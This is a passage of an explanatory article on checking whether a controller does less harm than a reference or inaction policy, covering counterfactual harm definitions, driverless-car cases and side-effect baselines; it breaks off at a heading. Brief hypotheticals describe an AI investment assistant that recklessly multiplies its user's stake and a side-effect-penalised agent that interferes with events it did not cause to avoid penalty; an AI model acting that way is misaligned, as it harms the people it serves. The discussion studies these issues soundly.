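# Verifying that a controller does less harm than a reference or inaction policy

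## What is being compared when a controller is checked against a reference?

A controller is a program or learned policy that chooses a system's actions as it observes its surroundings. Examples include the software that drives a driverless car and the much simpler program in a thermostat. Verifying a controller means establishing that it meets a stated requirement, by mathematical proof where feasible and by simulation or road testing otherwise. The most familiar safety requirements are absolute, such as a requirement that a car never hit anything. A comparative requirement is weaker and more complicated. It forbids only the collisions that some other driver would have avoided in the same situation. Such a requirement has no definite meaning until someone specifies that driver, and much of the subject's difficulty comes from doing so.

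Comparative requirements already have legal force in some places. In June 2026, a UN forum on vehicle standards approved the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems. These require the systems to drive at least as well as a competent human driver, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026).

### The parts of the comparison

In *Do No Harm*, Vaskov, Schwarting and Baker (2024) trained a controller to drive a simulated rover along a U-shaped corridor to a goal. Every half second, the controller sets an acceleration and a wheel angle. The environment is everything those commands act on: the corridor walls, the obstacle in the middle, the ground and, for modelling purposes, the rover's own wheels. A run, which computer scientists also call a "trace" or "path", is one complete execution from the starting position to the end of the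 episode.

The simulator draws the surface's friction coefficient at random from between 0.3 and 1.0. Friction is therefore an exogenous input, meaning that it affects the run but the controller can't affect it. With the rover starting from the same spot at the same speed, the same controller may stop it in time on a rough surface but let it slide into the wall on a slick one.

Engineers compare the controller with a reference policy. For the rover, this is a simple emergency routine that brakes as hard as possible and steers toward the centre of the corridor. Vaskov and colleagues call it the default policy, and other writers call it the baseline. Sometimes the reference has to represent the system doing nothing, and it is then called an inaction policy. For a vehicle already in motion, though, it is far from obvious whether "nothing" means braking or holding course.

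Proofs and calculations need a mathematical model of all this, usually a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP consists of states, actions and, for each state and action, a probability distribution over the next state. A crude MDP of the rover might have a state "two metres from the wall at full speed". In that state, the action "brake" might lead to "stopped" with probability 0.9 and to "crashed into the wall" with probability 0.1.

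A scheduler is a rule for choosing the next action wherever an MDP leaves it open. Dimitrova, Finkbeiner and Torfah (2020), in *Probabilistic Hyperproperties of Markov Decision Processes*, give the example of a car on a highway that may enter the opposite lane while another car approaches. To check whether the manoeuvre makes an accident more likely, they compare the probability of an accident under two schedulers that differ only in that one makes the manoeuvre. Once the controller is fixed, any remaining choices belong to the environment, such as whether the oncoming driver brakes, and a scheduler settles those too.

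The last piece is the structural causal model, in which each variable is a fixed function of its causes and of random noise. Kazemi and Paoletti (2022), in *Causal Temporal Reasoning for Markov Decision Processes*, rewrite an MDP in this form, following earlier work by Oberst and Sontag. Each random step of the MDP turns into an equation:

next state = f(current state, action, noise)

All the randomness is now in the noise term, which is exogenous, so once the noise has a value, the next state is certain. We can therefore keep the noise from a run, switch to a different policy, and work out how the run would have gone. Kazemi and Paoletti give the example of a robot that must reach a goal by a deadline without hitting obstacles. If it fails, we may want to know whether it would have failed under the same circumstances with another navigation policy. Simulating the other policy afresh is a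 poor way to find out, because the circumstances may have been so rare that new simulations hardly ever reproduce them.

### Collisions that nobody could have avoided

An advantage of requiring "no collision" is that a recording of a single run is enough to tell whether the run met the requirement. But some runs start when a collision is already unavoidable. *Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes* (2020) gives the roboticists Fraichard and Asama's definition of an inevitable collision state: a state from which every path the robot could take ends in a collision. A car travelling at 50 km/h is in such a state when someone steps out three metres ahead of it, however good its software.

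Test suites also contain such cases. *ReactBench-AD* (2026) is a benchmark that tests whether driving models react to objects inserted into their path. It marks a case as unavoidable if no constant braking of up to 8 m/s² along the car's path would have prevented the collision. With a look-ahead of half a second, 22% of the cases in one of its datasets and 28% in the other were unavoidable, while at longer look-aheads none were. These shares depend on where the benchmark places its objects, so they don't show how often such situations arise in real traffic. The criterion also covers only braking, and swerving might have prevented a few of the collisions. Still, in more than a fifth of the half-second cases, any controller that can only brake would fail a rule against all collisions.

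For Vaskov and colleagues, the problem arises earlier, during training. A common way to teach a controller a safety constraint is to penalize violations and keep raising the penalty until they stop. If some violations are unavoidable, the penalty grows without limit and learning becomes unstable. This is usually avoided by starting every training run well inside the safe region, which for the rover means standing still in the middle of the corridor. A controller trained this way seldom visits the edge of the safe region and may behave badly when it gets there.

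Vaskov and colleagues let the rover start anywhere in the corridor, already moving. The braking reference itself violated the constraint from half of those starting states. In their second task, parking a truck with a trailer, the figure was 22%. Their comparative constraint penalises the controller only for violations that the controller caused or made worse. A controller can always satisfy this constraint, because it can copy the reference if necessary.

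UN Regulation 157, adopted in 2021, uses a similar comparison for cars that drive themselves on motorways under limited conditions. For three types of motorway event, it uses models of a human driver to decide which accidents count as preventable, as *Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles* (2022) explains. If the model driver would have avoided the accident, the automated system must avoid it too. Otherwise, the system can only reduce the severity. The regulation rules out collisions that are "reasonably foreseeable and preventable", and *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving* (2025) points out that this wording allows some remaining risk from the start.

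### Ten road conditions

A controller can be compared with a reference in two quite different ways, as an invented example shows. A vehicle meets an obstacle on a road that is in one of ten equally likely conditions, numbered 1 to 10. The road condition is the exogenous input. A collision has a harm score of 1, and any other outcome scores 0. The reference policy holds course and collides in conditions 1 to 5. Controllers A and B are candidates to replace it.

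| Policy | Collides in conditions | Probability of collision | Collides where the reference would not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference (hold course) | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 50% | – |
| Controller A | 1, 2 | 20% | never |
| Controller B | 5, 6 | 20% | condition 6 (10%) |

A comparison of averages checks each controller's expected loss against the reference's. Because a collision counts as a loss of 1, the expected loss equals the probability of a collision, which is 0.2 for A, 0.2 for B and 0.5 for the reference. Both controllers pass by the same margin. The comparison doesn't require knowing which conditions the collisions happened in, so an engineer could test the controllers this week and the reference next month, on different stretches of road, provided that the mix of conditions was the same.

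The other method compares the controller and the reference run by run, under the same condition. A never does worse than the reference. Both collide in conditions 1 and 2, and only the reference collides in 3, 4 and 5. B does better than the reference in conditions 1 to 4 and no worse in 5. But in condition 6, B hits the obstacle, perhaps because it swerves and skids, while a vehicle holding course would have passed safely.

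That collision is B's counterfactual harm. Counterfactual harm is the loss in a run beyond what the reference would have produced under the same exogenous inputs, or zero if there is no excess. The literature has several formal versions of this definition. A's counterfactual harm is zero in all ten conditions. B's is 1 in condition 6 and zero in the others, so its average is 0.1.

The average hides this because the collisions a controller prevents offset the ones it adds. Across ten conditions, B prevents four of the reference's collisions and adds one, for a net gain of three. A prevents three and adds none, so its net gain is also three. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, prove more generally that a policy's advantage over the default in expected utility equals its expected benefit minus its expected harm. Anyone who maximises the average will therefore accept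 more harm if the benefit rises by the same amount.

Richens and colleagues give a medical example whose figures happen to match those of A and B. Half of the patients with a certain disease die if untreated. One treatment cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the other 40%, half of whom die. A second treatment cures 80% and kills 20%. Mortality is 20% under both, but the first treatment never kills a patient who would otherwise have lived. If the second treatment's fatal effect is independent of how the disease would have gone, half of the patients it kills, or 10% of all patients, would have recovered untreated. Richens and colleagues remark that doctors systematically favour the first treatment.

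The run-by-run check is stricter than the comparison of averages. If a controller's loss is no higher than the reference's in any condition, it cannot be higher on average, so a controller with no counterfactual harm always passes the comparison of averages. The converse is false, since B passes the comparison of averages but fails the run-by-run check. This check also needs a richer model. An MDP that gives only the chance of a collision under each policy (20%, 20% and 50%) cannot distinguish A from B. The model must include the road condition, as a structural causal model does with its noise term, to reveal the harm in condition 6.

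A and B tie on the average, so A is an easy choice. Often, though, the two checks favor different policies. Li, Wu and Shi (2026), in *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning*, construct a case with four patients who each receive either surgery or medication at two successive stages. Surgery at both stages gives the best total outcome, 30 points, but in half of the decisions the patient would have done better on medication. With surgery at the first stage and medication at the second, the total is 29 and the share of harmful decisions falls to a quarter. Choosing between these policies requires a judgment about whether one more point is worth the additional harm. Li and colleagues subtract a penalty for harm from the outcome, but someone still has to choose the size of the penalty.

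### The same two comparisons on real roads

Robotaxis have now driven enough to make both comparisons with real data. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, compared averages. They read the incident reports that US rules require operators to file, judged by hand which crashes a reasonable person would have reported to the police, and divided by the distance driven. Waymo's driverless cars were involved in 68% fewer such crashes per mile than human drivers in the same areas and years. This is good evidence about the rate, but it doesn't show whether any of the remaining crashes were of the condition 6 kind, because no Waymo trip in the data is matched with a human driver on the same street at the same second.

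The other kind of comparison holds the scene fixed and changes the driver. Waymo made one after a collision in Santa Monica, California, on 23 January 2026, when one of its cars struck a nine-year-old who had run into the road from between stopped vehicles near a school. She reported minor injuries. According to Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026), the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before impact. In the company's model, a fully attentive human driver in the same situation would have hit her at about 14 mph. If the loss rises with impact speed, the car's counterfactual harm relative to that modelled driver is zero, even though the car hit her.

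Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who works on autonomous vehicle safety, disputed the reference. He argued in Axios' *Robot vs. human* (2026) that a careful, competent driver would have adapted to the chaos of school drop-off beforehand, or taken another route, and would never have needed the panic stop. If that driver is the reference, the reference case has no collision, and the child's injuries count in full as harm. Both verdicts are compatible with everything known about how fast the car braked. They differ over who the reference driver is and how long before the emergency that driver takes over.

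The car's speed was lawful on the preliminary facts. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), published in March by the US agency that investigates transport accidents, the car was doing 17 mph where the limit was 25, about 40 feet past the end of a 15 mph zone. The agency had not yet determined a probable cause. But Koopman's point does not depend on the speed limit, and research on motorway driving gives it some support. The two driver models in the original Regulation 157 either brake fully once they identify a danger or do not react at all. *Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles* compares them with a model driver who also slows gently in anticipation. Fewer scenarios count as unpreventable when that driver is the reference.

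## When does a controller harm someone, and by how much?

Waymo and Koopman disagreed about the reference driver in Santa Monica, but both judged the car by how the child would have fared with someone else driving. Philosophers call this the counterfactual comparative account of harm. Johansson and Risberg, who argue against the account in *A Simple Analysis of Harm*, define it as the view that an event harms a person if she would have been better off had the event not occurred. Hanna defends the account in *Harm* and interprets "would have been" as a comparison with the closest possible world in which the event doesn't happen. According to *The worse than nothing account of harm* (2025), the account is currently the most popular one.

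An engineer can't yet compute harm from this account. A controller that doesn't brake still does something else, so "had the event not occurred" doesn't specify what to compare braking with. The account also can show only whether harm occurred, but comparing two controllers usually requires knowing how much.

### A formula for harm

Richens and colleagues supply both missing pieces. They compare the action with a named default action, and they measure the difference in utility, a number for how good an outcome is for the person affected. For a model with finitely many outcomes, the harm of an action whose outcome is known is

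h(a, x, y; M) = sum over y* of P(Y_ā = y* | a, x, y; M) × max{0, U(ā, x, y*) − U(a, x, y)}

The controller took action a in context x, and outcome y followed. The context is anything the action can't influence. The default action is ā, and y* is an outcome it might have led to. M is the structural causal model. U scores outcomes for the affected person, regardless of what the controller maximises. P(Y_ā = y* | a, x, y; M) is the probability that the default action would have led to y*, given the observed action, context and outcome. The maximum sets the difference in U to zero wherever the default would have done no better, so a benefit in one case can't cancel a harm in another.

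Suppose a collision has a utility of −1 and any other outcome has a utility of 0, and a recording shows that controller B hit the obstacle but not which of the ten road conditions it faced. B collides only in conditions 5 and 6, so each now has a probability of one half. In condition 5 the reference would also have collided, so the difference in utility is 0. In condition 6 it would have passed safely, so the difference is 0 − (−1) = 1. The harm is therefore ½ × 0 + ½ × 1 = 0.5. Multiplying this by B's 0.2 chance of a collision gives the same average as before, 0.1.

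Swapping the two utilities inside the maximum gives the benefit, which averages 0.4 for B and 0.3 for A. The theorem that expected benefit minus expected harm equals the gain in expected utility holds here. The difference is 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3 for B and 0.3 − 0 = 0.3 for A, and both policies raise expected utility by 0.3, from −0.5 to −0.2.

For any two numbers u and v, max{0, u − v} − max{0, v − u} = u − v. Benefit minus harm is therefore the difference between the two utilities. The average of this difference equals the difference between the average utilities, so it does not depend on which run of the controller is paired with which run of the reference.

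The same formula gives a harm of 0 for Richens and colleagues' treatment 1, which never kills, and 0.1 for their treatment 2, which cures 80% of patients and kills the 20% who are allergic to it. The second figure depends on their assumption that allergic patients are as likely as other patients to be robust enough to recover untreated, which can't be confirmed from the recovery rates. The harm could range from 0, if no allergic patients are robust, to 0.2, if all of them are.

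### Trading harm against benefit

An agent that maximises expected utility has no preference between A and B. Richens and colleagues break such ties by having the agent maximise U − λh, where U is utility, h is harm and λ is the agent's harm aversion. At λ = 4, the agent accepts one more unit of expected harm only in return for five units of benefit.

Their investment example shows how this differs from ordinary caution. Alice invests $80 in the stock market, with an expected return of $100 and a standard deviation of $100. Her AI assistant can multiply the investment by up to 20, cancel it and return the $80, or make a clever trade that adds $10 to whatever she would have earned. The default is to leave her investment alone. An assistant that maximises expected return multiplies the investment by 20, so if Alice would have lost $100, she now loses $2,000. An assistant that penalises variance,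 the standard remedy in portfolio theory, never makes the clever trade. It multiplies the investment when the penalty is small and cancels it when the penalty is large, because it treats market swings as if it had caused them.

An assistant that penalises harm never cancels, but it chooses the free $10 only once λ reaches about 12. Below that, it multiplies by 20, just like the reckless assistant, so the penalty doesn't protect Alice.

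Scoring a death under treatment 2 as worse than a death under treatment 1 doesn't require a causal model, but Richens and colleagues prove that no such scoring gives the same caution in every environment. They call an action strictly harmful if some alternative offers at least as much expected utility with less expected harm. Their result covers any objective that depends only on the context, the action and the outcome, provided that no action's worst result beats another's best. For every such objective, there is some change in how outcomes come about after which the objective favours, or at least permits, a strictly harmful action, even if the agent is retrained in the changed environment.

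The proof uses pairs of worlds with identical outcome statistics. In one world, some of the patients who die under treatment 2 would have recovered untreated, while nobody who dies under treatment 1 would have. In the other world, the treatments swap roles. Mortality is 20% under either treatment and 50% without treatment in both worlds, so an agent choosing between the treatments must rank them the same way in both, and in one world its ranking is wrong. The theorem therefore shows that no scoring scheme is safe in every environment. It does not establish how likely a change from one world to the other is, and such an exact swap would be a strange coincidence in a real hospital.

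Richens and colleagues also applied their formula to aripiprazole, an antipsychotic drug, using a dose-response model built from randomised trials. Utility is the improvement in symptoms, and the default is a dose of zero. The dose with the largest average effect is 19.3 mg a day. A somewhat lower dose reduces expected harm by 90% and the effect by only 2%.

The absolute quantities behind the percentages are small. With the published parameters, the formula gives an expected harm of roughly 0.005 points on the symptom scale at a dose of 19.3 mg, compared with an average improvement of about 10 points. Lowering the optimal dose to 17.3 mg requires a harm aversion of 100. Because utility covers only symptoms, the drug's side effects don't count as harm.

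### A default utility in place of a default action

Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, start from whether the action caused a bad outcome. The obvious test is the "but-for" test: an action causes an outcome if the outcome would not have happened but for the action. They use a more permissive notion, actual causation, and phrase it as a contrast. Doing x rather than x′ causes outcome o rather than o′ if three things are true:

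- Both x and o actually happened.
- Switching from x to x′ would have produced o′, where the analyst may hold any set of other variables at the values they actually took.
- The cause has no superfluous parts.

An action then harms a person if it meets conditions H1 and H2, and strictly harms her if it also meets H3:

- **H1.** The outcome's utility is below a default utility d, roughly what the person was entitled to expect.
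- **H2.** For some alternative action x′ and some better outcome o′, doing x rather than x′ caused o rather than o′.
- **H3.** Simply switching to x′, with nothing else held fixed, would not have left her worse off than she is.

In their main example, a driverless car carrying Bob detects a stationary vehicle on the highway and will hit it in 8 seconds. The system's rules allow a human 10 seconds to take over, so the car steers into the safety fence without alerting Bob. The crash injures him, though less badly than hitting the vehicle would have. No injury scores 1, hitting the fence scores 0.5, hitting the vehicle scores 0, and d is 1.

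H1 holds because 0.5 is less than 1. H2 also holds. If the car had done nothing, and we hold fixed the fact that it never hit the stationary vehicle, then in that imaginary case it hits nothing and Bob scores 1. The car therefore harmed him. H3 fails because doing nothing would actually have led to a score of 0, so the manufacturer can admit harm and plead that the alternative was worse. Bob says the car should have alerted him, and that he would have swerved round the vehicle unhurt. If he is right, H3 holds for that alternative and the car strictly harmed him.

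Under Richens and colleagues' formula, the same disagreement is about which action is the default. Harm is 0 if the default is to do nothing, and 0.5 if the default is to alert Bob and he drives as well as he says.

Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *Quantifying Harm*, turn their definition into a number:

harm = max{0, min(d, u(o′)) − u(o)}

Here u is the utility function, and the analyst picks the alternative and the outcome o′ that make the result largest. The minimum keeps the baseline for measuring harm from exceeding either the default or what was achievable. For example, a waiter who expects a $20 tip is not harmed by a $5 tip if the diner has only $5.

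Beckers and colleagues leave H3 out of this number because it rarely matters, but it does matter for Bob. Steering into the fence scores 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. Doing nothing also scores 0.5 − 0 = 0.5, because the best alternative outcome was the fence. Minimising this quantity would therefore give a controller no reason to choose a mild injury over a severe one. They also mention a strict version, which is zero wherever H3 fails. It gives sensible scores of 0 for the fence and 0.5 for doing nothing.

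The harm attributed to the two treatments also changes under the definition of Beckers and colleagues, who take being cured as the default and compare each treatment with every alternative, including the other treatment. Treatment 1 then harms 16% of all patients, because 20% die under it and treatment 2 would have cured 80% of those. Treatment 2 harms all of the 20% it kills. Treatment 1 is still less harmful, but the gap shrinks from ten percentage points to four.

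Averaging such numbers over uncertain outcomes can favor a policy most people don't want. Beckers and colleagues give the example of a driverless car whose chance of a fatal accident is one in a million per trip at the speed limit and half that at 80% of the limit. They score a quick safe trip as 1, a slow safe trip as 0.9 and a fatal crash as −1,000,000. With a default of 1, expected harm is about 0.5 at the limit and 0.1 at the lower speed, yet most people want a car that drives at the limit. Beckers and colleagues suggest weighting probabilities as people do, which in this case means treating one in a million as zero. Those weights may describe buyers well, but a safety engineer who used them would leave fatal crashes out of the calculation.

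### A crash that would have happened anyway

Suppose a car's main controller steers into a barrier. If it had stayed in its lane, a faulty backup controller would have taken over a second later and hit the same barrier just as hard. By the but-for test, the main controller did no harm compared with staying in lane, because the passengers would have been hurt anyway, but most people would say that the controller hurt them.

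Philosophers call this pre-emption, and *The worse than nothing account of harm* reports that many regard it as the most important challenge to the counterfactual comparative account. Beckers and colleagues give another example, in which a military drone mistakenly bombs a refugee camp just before rebels would have killed everyone in it.

Both definitions can give the intuitive verdict, in much the same way. Beckers and colleagues hold the backup fixed at doing nothing, as it actually did. Staying in lane would then have avoided the crash, so the main controller caused it. Richens and colleagues also have a path-specific version of their formula, which ignores any effect that passes through chosen variables, here the backup. They call the result direct harm, to distinguish it from the total harm that the basic formula measures.

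The modeller has to choose between direct harm and total harm. Richens and colleagues show why with two stories that share the same equations. In one, Alice steals $1 from Bob, which stops Eve from stealing $2. In the other, Alice shoots Bob dead to stop Eve from torturing him to death. People tend to see harm in the theft but not in the shooting, so Richens and colleagues use direct harm for the theft and total harm for the shooting. Beckers and colleagues object that this lets the modeller tailor the result, and they ask for a principled way of choosing which causal paths to count.

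For controllers, the choice between the total and direct figures can depend on the decision being made. An engineer considering replacing the main controller needs the total figure, because a new controller would leave the passengers no safer while the faulty backup remains. A court apportioning blame would want the direct figure.

Even a controller that never does worse than the reference, such as A, can cause harm on Beckers and colleagues' definition. A's collisions in conditions 1 and 2 count as harmless relative to the reference, which would have collided too. But suppose A collided by swerving into a barrier, whereas the reference would have hit the obstacle. If the default is a safe trip, A strictly harms its passengers in both conditions, because staying on course would have been safe if we hold fixed that the car never touched the obstacle.

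### Failing to help

The counterfactual comparative account also seems to imply harm where there is none. Alice thinks about giving Bob a set of golf clubs but decides to keep them. Bob would have been better off with the clubs, so on the plain account she has harmed him.

Both definitions avoid this through the default. Richens and colleagues take keeping the clubs as the default action, and no action does harm compared with itself. Beckers and colleagues set the default utility to that of having no clubs, so H1 fails. If Alice were a shop clerk and Bob had already paid, the default would change under both definitions, and keeping the clubs would count as harm. Likewise, a driverless car that passes a stranded motorist does no harm if the reference policy also drives on, but may do some if the reference policy calls for help. Choosing the default takes a moral judgement that neither definition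 supplies.

Richens and colleagues give a variant that is harder for accounts that define harm using a default utility. Eve plans to rob Bob, but she wouldn't dare if he were holding a golf club. Alice doesn't know about the plan and keeps her clubs, and Eve robs him. To count the robbery as harm, these accounts must set the default utility higher than the utility of being robbed. But then they also count Alice as harming Bob, because giving him a club would have prevented the robbery. Accounts that use a default action avoid this problem because Alice and Eve can have different default actions.

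### Objections in both directions

Beckers and colleagues object that, on the rival definition, the default action can never be harmful. If a doctor prescribes what the guidelines recommend and a rare allergic reaction leaves the patient far worse off than the illness did, the harm is zero when the guideline is the default. Richens and colleagues answer that a default is only a baseline for comparison and does not imply moral approval. Someone who asks whether the drug harmed the patient is comparing it with no drug, and against that baseline the harm is positive.

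A related complaint is that with "no treatment" as the default, minimising harm alone favours a hospital that treats nobody over one that uses treatment 2, because treating nobody harms nobody. With utility included, treatment 2 scores 0.8 − 0.1λ and no treatment scores 0.5, so no treatment scores higher only if λ is above 3. Still, a reference policy can be unsafe even though its counterfactual harm is zero by construction. The reference in the ten road conditions collides half the time.

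In the other direction, Richens and colleagues argue that actual causation counts too many cases as harm. Suppose a soldier is drowning while his officer watches from the bank. If the officer attempts a rescue, one enemy sniper will shoot the soldier, and if he stays put, a second sniper will. The officer stays put and the soldier dies, though the officer could not have saved him. Under actual causation, an analyst may hold fixed the fact that the first sniper never fired. A rescue would then have succeeded, so the officer counts as having harmed the soldier. The journal version of *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2024) concedes that actual causation is not a fully solved problem, because cases with the same causal structure can prompt opposite intuitions. It sets this aside as a problem for theories of causation in general.

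A default utility can also hide harm. If Alice steals money from Bob and a colleague makes up the loss, Bob has as much money as he did before the theft, so H1 fails and the definition counts the theft as harmless.

Establishing H2 can also take a lot of computation, because it may mean trying every alternative action with every set of facts to hold fixed. A model with only sixty yes-or-no variables has about 10^18 such sets. Beckers and colleagues prove that deciding whether an action caused harm is DP-complete. This makes it at least as hard as NP-complete problems, so no method can always solve it in time polynomial in the model's size unless P = NP. Richens and colleagues point out that the computation is intractable even for their model of a single drug, because its doses and outcomes are continuous.

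Beckers and colleagues reply that models for judging harm will usually be small, that symmetries should help with large ones, and that the but-for test, which often suffices, is quick to compute. But relying on the but-for test means giving up their answer to pre-emption. Their reply is convincing for a court that reconstructs one crash from a dozen relevant facts, but much less so for an engineer who checks a learned controller over millions of simulated runs with thousands of steps each. In a simulator the exogenous inputs are known, so Richens and colleagues' basic formula needs only one extra run of the reference for each run of the controller.

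### Harm as a difference in averages

Sarvet and Stensrud (2023), in *Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine*, offer a definition that avoids what-if questions about individuals. A treatment does interventionist harm to a patient if, among patients who share her known relevant features L, expected utility is lower with the treatment than without it:

E[utility with treatment | L] < E[utility without treatment | L]

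A randomised trial can measure both sides of the comparison. By this test, neither treatment 1 nor treatment 2 harms anyone, since 80% of patients survive under each and only 50% survive untreated. Controller B also passes. A controller does interventionist harm if its outcomes are worse on average than those of the reference or inaction policy in any set of circumstances that can be told apart in advance.

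Sarvet and Stensrud argue from medical practice that a doctor meets the standard of due care by prescribing a treatment that trials have found no worse than the alternative, even though some patients would have done better without it.

How much the two kinds of harm differ depends on what L contains. If nothing distinguishes the ten road conditions beforehand, B does no interventionist harm. If a sensor can detect condition 6, L includes it. B is certain to do worse than the reference in that condition, so using B there is also interventionist harm.

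Mueller and Pearl objected that a rational decision maker can't ignore counterfactuals. Sarvet and Stensrud (2024), in *Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"*, reply that people who use counterfactual harm and people who reject it will make equivalent decisions in uncontroversial settings. The choice between treatments 1 and 2 is evidently not such a setting. In *Quantifying Harm*, Beckers and colleagues reduce the dispute to one number, λ. Mueller and Pearl seem to favour treating a patient only if the probability of benefit exceeds (1 + λ) times the probability of harm. At λ = 0, this is the ordinary comparison of averages, but a higher λ can lead to more deaths. Treatment 2 benefits 40% of patients and harms 10%, so if it is the only treatment available, anyone with a λ above 3 will withhold it, even though it would lower mortality from 50% to 20%.

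### Is the concept worth keeping?

Ben Bradley argued in 2012 that philosophers should replace the notion of harm with better-behaved ones. He thought the comparative account faced seemingly fatal counterexamples, especially cases of pre-emption and omission, and that no alternative had won wide acceptance. He called harm a "Frankensteinian jumble" and wrote that it deserves to "go the way of phlogiston", the substance that chemists once thought burning things gave off.

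Beckers and colleagues answer that causal models resolve many of the puzzles and let people state exactly what they still disagree about, such as the default. Johansson and Risberg defend the concept by defining harming someone simply as adversely affecting her well-being. This definition fits the awkward cases well, but they don't analyse "adversely affect", so an engineer has nothing to calculate. *Doing Away with Skepticism about Harm* (2025) examines the claims in support of scepticism and concludes that none makes a good case.

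This dispute matters less for controllers than for ethics. Fixing the reference, the loss function and the causal model determines the controller's excess loss over the reference under the same exogenous inputs, whether or not that loss should be called harm. Excess loss is arguably the kind of better-behaved notion that Bradley asked for.

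## What does doing nothing mean for a system that never stops running?

To measure a controller's excess loss over an inaction policy, we first have to specify that policy. This is easy in a drug trial, because a patient can receive a dose of zero. A car on a motorway has no equivalent, because its motor, brakes and steering respond continuously to whatever signal reaches them, and they respond to a missing signal too. Computer scientists call a program that keeps responding to its surroundings, with no natural end, a reactive system.

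Control engineers face a small version of this problem when a command sent over a wireless link fails to arrive, because the plant (the machine under control) must still do something. Schenato (2009), in *To zero or to hold control inputs with lossy links?*, compared the two simplest rules: setting the plant's input to zero (zero-input) and keeping the previous command in force (hold-input). Neither rule was always better, even for systems whose state is a single number. *Optimal Control for Discrete-time NCSs with Input Delay and Markovian Packet Losses* (2020) favours holding in most cases, especially while a system is still settling, and mentions a compromise in which the plant discards a held command once it is too old.

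### Five ways for a car to do nothing

Suppose a car is going round a bend with a radius of 200 metres at 20 metres per second (72 km/h). Its controller, like the rover's, sets an acceleration and a wheel angle. "Doing nothing" could mean at least five things here.

Doing nothing could mean sending a zero command. With zero acceleration and the wheels straight, a car in a bend keeps its speed and leaves the bend along a tangent. It starts to cross the edge of an ordinary lane after about a second, and after three seconds it is about 9 metres off course. This result depends on how the engineers happened to design the interface. If the controller set a target speed instead of an acceleration, a zero command would stop the car.

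Doing nothing could also mean holding the last command. The wheels then stay turned, and the car follows the bend until the road straightens. Three seconds later, it is again about 9 metres off course, this time towards the inside of the bend. If the last command was to brake, the car stops, and if it was to accelerate, the car speeds up.

If a car's controller failed, most passengers would probably want the car to stop safely. The rover's emergency routine is a safe stop of this kind, but it is hardly inaction. It has to locate the road and steer along it, so it is a second controller that can fail in its own ways.

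Fourth, doing nothing can mean that a human takes over. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) describes a version that Kosoy proposed in a 2021 blog post. The agent can delegate to a human at every step, and the baseline is the expected performance of an agent that always delegates. In a car, the handover takes time. Beckers and colleagues' highway example allowed the human 10 seconds, and the analyst still has to decide what the car does in those seconds and how well the human drives afterwards.

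Finally, doing nothing can mean that the system was never deployed. Armstrong and Levinstein, whose 2017 paper brought the comparison with inaction into research on the side effects of AI, imagined a world in which nobody had ever switched the system on. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, point out that this differs slightly from a system that is present but takes no action, because its presence can influence its surroundings. The difference is substantial for a car, because a car stopped in its lane is an obstacle, while a car that was never deployed isn't on the road and its passenger may be driving herself in another one.

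### When the inaction begins

The analyst must also say when the inaction starts and how long it lasts. Suppose "nothing" means a zero command, and the car left a parking space ten minutes ago and has just entered the bend.

If the reference is inactive from the start of the run, it is still in the parking space and can't hit anything on the bend. If it is inactive for a single half-second step and then resumes normal driving, it drifts about 25 centimetres towards the outside of the bend and steers back. If it is inactive from the bend onward, it leaves the road. The choice changes how much harm is counted when the real car brushes a cyclist. If the reference is the parked car, all her injuries count. If it is the car that was inactive for half a second, they count only if that car would have missed her. If it is the car that leaves the road, and that car would have hit her much harder,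 the real car is counted as doing her no harm.

Comparing over a single step is convenient when each decision has its own outcome, as in medicine. Li and colleagues define harm by comparing one action's outcome with another's at each time step, for a patient in the same state, and averaging the shortfalls. A steering error whose effect appears twenty steps later would need a longer comparison.

Inaction from now on has the advantage of requiring only a forecast from the present state, as Naiff and Goel (2023) note in *Low-impact agency*. Inaction from the start requires an analyst to reconstruct what would have happened if the controller had never acted, which means simulating months of history for a controller that has run for months. Such a controller may not have an obvious start either. An experiment in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error from numerical rewards,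 begins at step 0 because the experimenter resets the simulator. But if a power-grid controller replaced its predecessor without an interruption, somebody has to choose the start date.

### Three baselines from research on side effects

The most careful work on these choices comes from researchers who wanted to train agents (programs that choose actions, like controllers) without side effects. A side effect is a disruption that the task didn't require, such as a vase that a robot breaks while crossing a room. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, subtract a penalty from the agent's reward at every step:

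total reward = task reward − β × d(current state, baseline state)

Here d measures how far the world has moved from a baseline state, and β sets how much that matters. They assume that the agent has a "noop", an action with the same effect as being switched off for one step. They then compare three baselines:

- The starting-state baseline is the state of the world when the agent began.
- The inaction baseline is the state the world would be in now if the agent had taken only noops since the beginning.
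- The stepwise inaction baseline is the state the world would be in now if the agent had acted as it did until the previous step and then taken one noop in place of its last action.

As *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* observes, this research uses the baseline as a reference point for measuring impact and constraining behaviour, not as a standard of performance. The penalty may therefore apply to any change, including an improvement, whereas counterfactual harm counts only losses. The faults of the three baselines also arise when checking a finished controller, though not always in the same form.

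#### Interference

Krakovna and colleagues illustrate the fault of the starting-state baseline with a conveyor-belt sushi restaurant. The agent only has to walk to a goal square. The belt moves one square after each of the agent's actions, and a hungry human eats the dish if it reaches the end. The agent cannot bring the sushi back once it is eaten, so the world can no longer return to its starting state and the penalty rises. The agent can prevent this by taking the dish off the belt. Stopping a change that the agent did not cause is called interference. A check with the same baseline would wrongly count the eaten sushi as harm caused by the controller.

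The inaction baseline removes the fault, because the human also eats the sushi in the run where the agent does nothing.

#### Offsetting

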